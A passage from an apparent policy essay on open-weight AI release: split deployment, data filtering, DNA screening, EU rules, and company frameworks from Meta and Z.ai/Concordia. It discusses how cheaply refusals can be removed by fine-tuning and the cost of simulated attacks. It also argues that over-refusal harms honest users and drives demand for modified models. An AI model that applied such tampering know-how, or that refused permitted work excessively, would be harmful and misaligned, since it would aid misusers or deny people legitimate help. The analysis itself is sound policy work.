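Researchers have looked for technical compromises between hosting and release. In a split deployment, the user runs most of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. This is a form of remote authorisation, since the model can't produce output without the server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and that nobody knows how much of a large model the developer must withhold. The constant exchange of data also slows the model down.

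Another method would give users an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Current versions can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 is at least 28,000 times larger than those. For now, developers of leading models have to choose mainly between hosting the whole model and publishing it.

### Publishing a model with some knowledge missing

A developer could filter the training data so that the published model never learns certain dangerous facts. In tests on small models, models trained this way resisted tampering much better than those with any safeguard added later. But how well the method works depends on how much material the developer removes.

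When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Its researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Less encouragingly, with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as expected from its general ability. Halving the text apparently wasn't enough to weaken the model's biology, perhaps because the remaining half covered most of the same facts.

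A model that can search the web may be able to look up information it lacks. Casper and colleagues reply that experts search for technical answers better than other people do, so a model without background knowledge may also search less well. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate biologists. A developer could reduce this loss by publishing the filtered model and hosting a fuller one for vetted laboratories, but that would normally mean paying for two large training runs. Z.ai and Concordia AI describe research that may eventually make this cheaper by letting developers train certain abilities into separate modules and leave those modules out of the release. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale.

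### Controls on what the user still needs

A control outside the model, such as screening at a DNA supplier, applies equally to someone with an open-weight model, someone who has tricked a hosted model and someone who learned everything from textbooks. The new US policy on DNA synthesis is therefore also a safeguard against AI misuse, although it doesn't cover buyers who receive no federal money.

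Such controls could also affect which models are safe to publish. Meta says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that its risk assessments may consider whether someone misusing a model could get computing power, restricted materials or laboratory facilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a model doubled the number of people who could attempt an attack, but a new check on DNA orders stopped four in five of them. There would be 60% fewer successful attempts than before either change. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because those who got past the check would tend to be more capable.

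A developer that relies on these barriers needs evidence that they hold. It can't assume that every supplier screens orders just because the best ones do. If a barrier later weakens, the developer can't take the model back.

Computing power is a weaker point of control for people who want to use an existing model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it tested. These figures are based on providers' advertised prices, but they suggest that a single attempt may need little computing. Tampering can also be cheap, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues.

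Companies that rent out computers for running very large models can still check their customers, but this works only while such models are too big to run at home. The proposed controls in AI chips mainly target large training projects and smuggling, so they would do little about one person running a finished model.

Someone using an AI model to hack needs a target with an unfixed flaw. Even if defenders find the flaw first, installing the fix everywhere may take much longer than writing it. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed how an attacker with an open-weight model could exploit that delay. Funding faster automatic updates would help against every open-weight model, including those already downloaded.

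In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the broader case for this approach. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on making every model well behaved or on limiting who has one. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study how to improve it.

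Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations adapt much more slowly than AI improves, which should delay many of AI's effects. But the same slowness also affects defensive measures, such as hospitals replacing old computers and governments writing screening rules. A small criminal group may adapt faster than its victims because it has no formal procurement process. Resilience still seems essential, because models already in circulation will remain there whatever developers decide next. It will take years to build, which strengthens the case for staged access in the meantime.

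Outside controls are much less effective against harms that require no scarce material and no vulnerable computer. Websites can remove abusive images and the police can prosecute people who make them, but these responses usually come after someone has been hurt.

### The argument over open release

Advocates of open-weight models argue first that owners gain privacy, a model that nobody can withdraw, and the ability to work offline and to adapt the model to a language or profession that large companies neglect.

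Open weights also help safety research. Thinking Machines says researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusal training is. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims, although weights alone don't reveal the training data or let anyone fully repeat the training.

Advocates also worry about the concentration of power. In August 2026 Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, along with an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He criticised American restrictions for benefiting foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*) and objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). Earlier in the year, Meta had declined to release the weights of its stronger Muse Spark model on safety grounds, but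 it now promised to open a version of it.

The worry about concentrated power is reasonable even though Meta has a commercial interest in the outcome. If a few companies hosted all the capable models, they could decide which research to permit and which customers to serve. Open-weight models also help new competitors. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training Inkling.

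Critics emphasise that a release can't be undone and that models keep getting more capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiered release, argues for acting before there is clear evidence of harm, since by then it may be too late. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, responded to Zuckerberg by citing recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Those incidents are evidence that AI models can be dangerous, but not necessarily that publishing their weights made them so.

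Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and Thinking Machines made the same argument about Inkling. This is a good defence of a model that is less capable than the best one already public. The developer of the best open-weight model can't use it, because that model's release sets the new baseline that others will cite.

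The Z.ai and Concordia framework instead compares models with the best closed ones. It would require the most intensive testing for models that exceed them, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. That could be too lenient, because a model six months behind the closed ones may still be the most capable one available to misusers without restrictions. Comparing new models with the best open-weight models, while keeping a fixed upper limit, would direct scrutiny better.

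*Beyond the Binary* points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ greatly in capability and risk. Most open-weight releases are small or specialised, and heavy rules for all of them would burden researchers and start-ups while adding very little safety. The case for restricting release is strongest for the few models that would give the public a seriously dangerous ability for the first time.

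Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing modified copies, but don't call for a ban on open release. One problem is whether developers can build enough tamper-resistance into a model to create a meaningful barrier. If further research shows that they can't, the decision to release a model will depend almost entirely on what it can do and how well prepared everyone else is.

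### European rules and developers' own frameworks

The European Union's AI Act has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply.

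A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Willison gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens for Inkling, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put Inkling just over the threshold, although its developers have said it isn't among the most capable models.

Some of these duties accomplish less after a model is released. Cybersecurity can prevent thieves from taking a model before its release, but there is nothing to steal once anyone can download the weights. A developer also can't report incidents on private computers if it never hears about them. The duty to evaluate should do the most good, provided that evaluators also test the model after tampering with it.

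Someone who modifies a model significantly can become legally responsible for it as a provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. For Inkling, renting that much computing would cost around $10 million, far more than it costs to remove a model's refusals. Under that threshold, most people who publish modified models would not count as providers, and many are anonymous. Z.ai and Concordia AI treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

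China's national cybersecurity standards committee has recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell people about the risks of downloaded models. The recommendations resemble licence terms more than a barrier to release. They should help businesses that want to behave responsibly but don't know how.

Company frameworks give more detail about the decision to publish. Meta's covers catastrophic risks from hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta says that if it is considering releasing a model's weights, it will train the model further in the dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. OpenAI used a similar method for gpt-oss.

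For hacking, Meta begins with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. It requires harder, more realistic tests only if the model reaches a 75% success rate in at least one category. Meta then provisionally treats the model as high risk and won't deploy it in the planned form until it has completed those tests. The company also promises to publish a report with each major release and to update it when a closed model becomes open.

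Z.ai and Concordia AI sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone must remain acceptably safe even after tampering, and its developer can publish the weights. The developer restricts or stages the release of models in the yellow zone and suspends the release of those in the red zone. The boundaries depend on society's defences as well as the model's abilities, so a model might be unsafe to publish now but acceptable after those defences improve.

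This is sensible in principle, but it leaves a lot to judgement. A developer under commercial pressure may overestimate how well prepared hospitals and software companies are. Meta's framework likewise leaves the final decision to the company's own executives. Outside testers with access to the weights and the right to publish their findings before release would be a useful check on both.

### What safeguards cost honest owners

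Most people who use a restricted model have no harmful purpose. Refusals can stop a security team from studying an attack or a doctor from learning about a poison. Meta acknowledges that attack is hard to separate from defence in cybersecurity, and says it will try to reduce unnecessary refusals and give trusted customers more access.

Vetting also favours universities and large companies, which can prove their identity and purpose much more easily than an independent researcher, a small charity or a new business in a poor country. If developers reserve the most useful abilities for approved organisations, they may exclude some of the people open-weight models were supposed to help. Published criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal would make vetting fairer.

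Excessive refusals can also make the guardrails on open-weight models less effective. Honest owners whose requests keep being refused have a reason to download a version modified to refuse less, and their demand encourages people to make more of these versions, which misusers can then download too.

Developers could reduce that demand by training open-weight models to refuse only a short list of seriously dangerous requests. They could offer broader filters separately to businesses that want them, such as those serving children. Banknote detection has probably lasted partly because its list of targets is short too. A model with narrow refusals would still be easy to tamper with, but fewer people would have a reason to do it.
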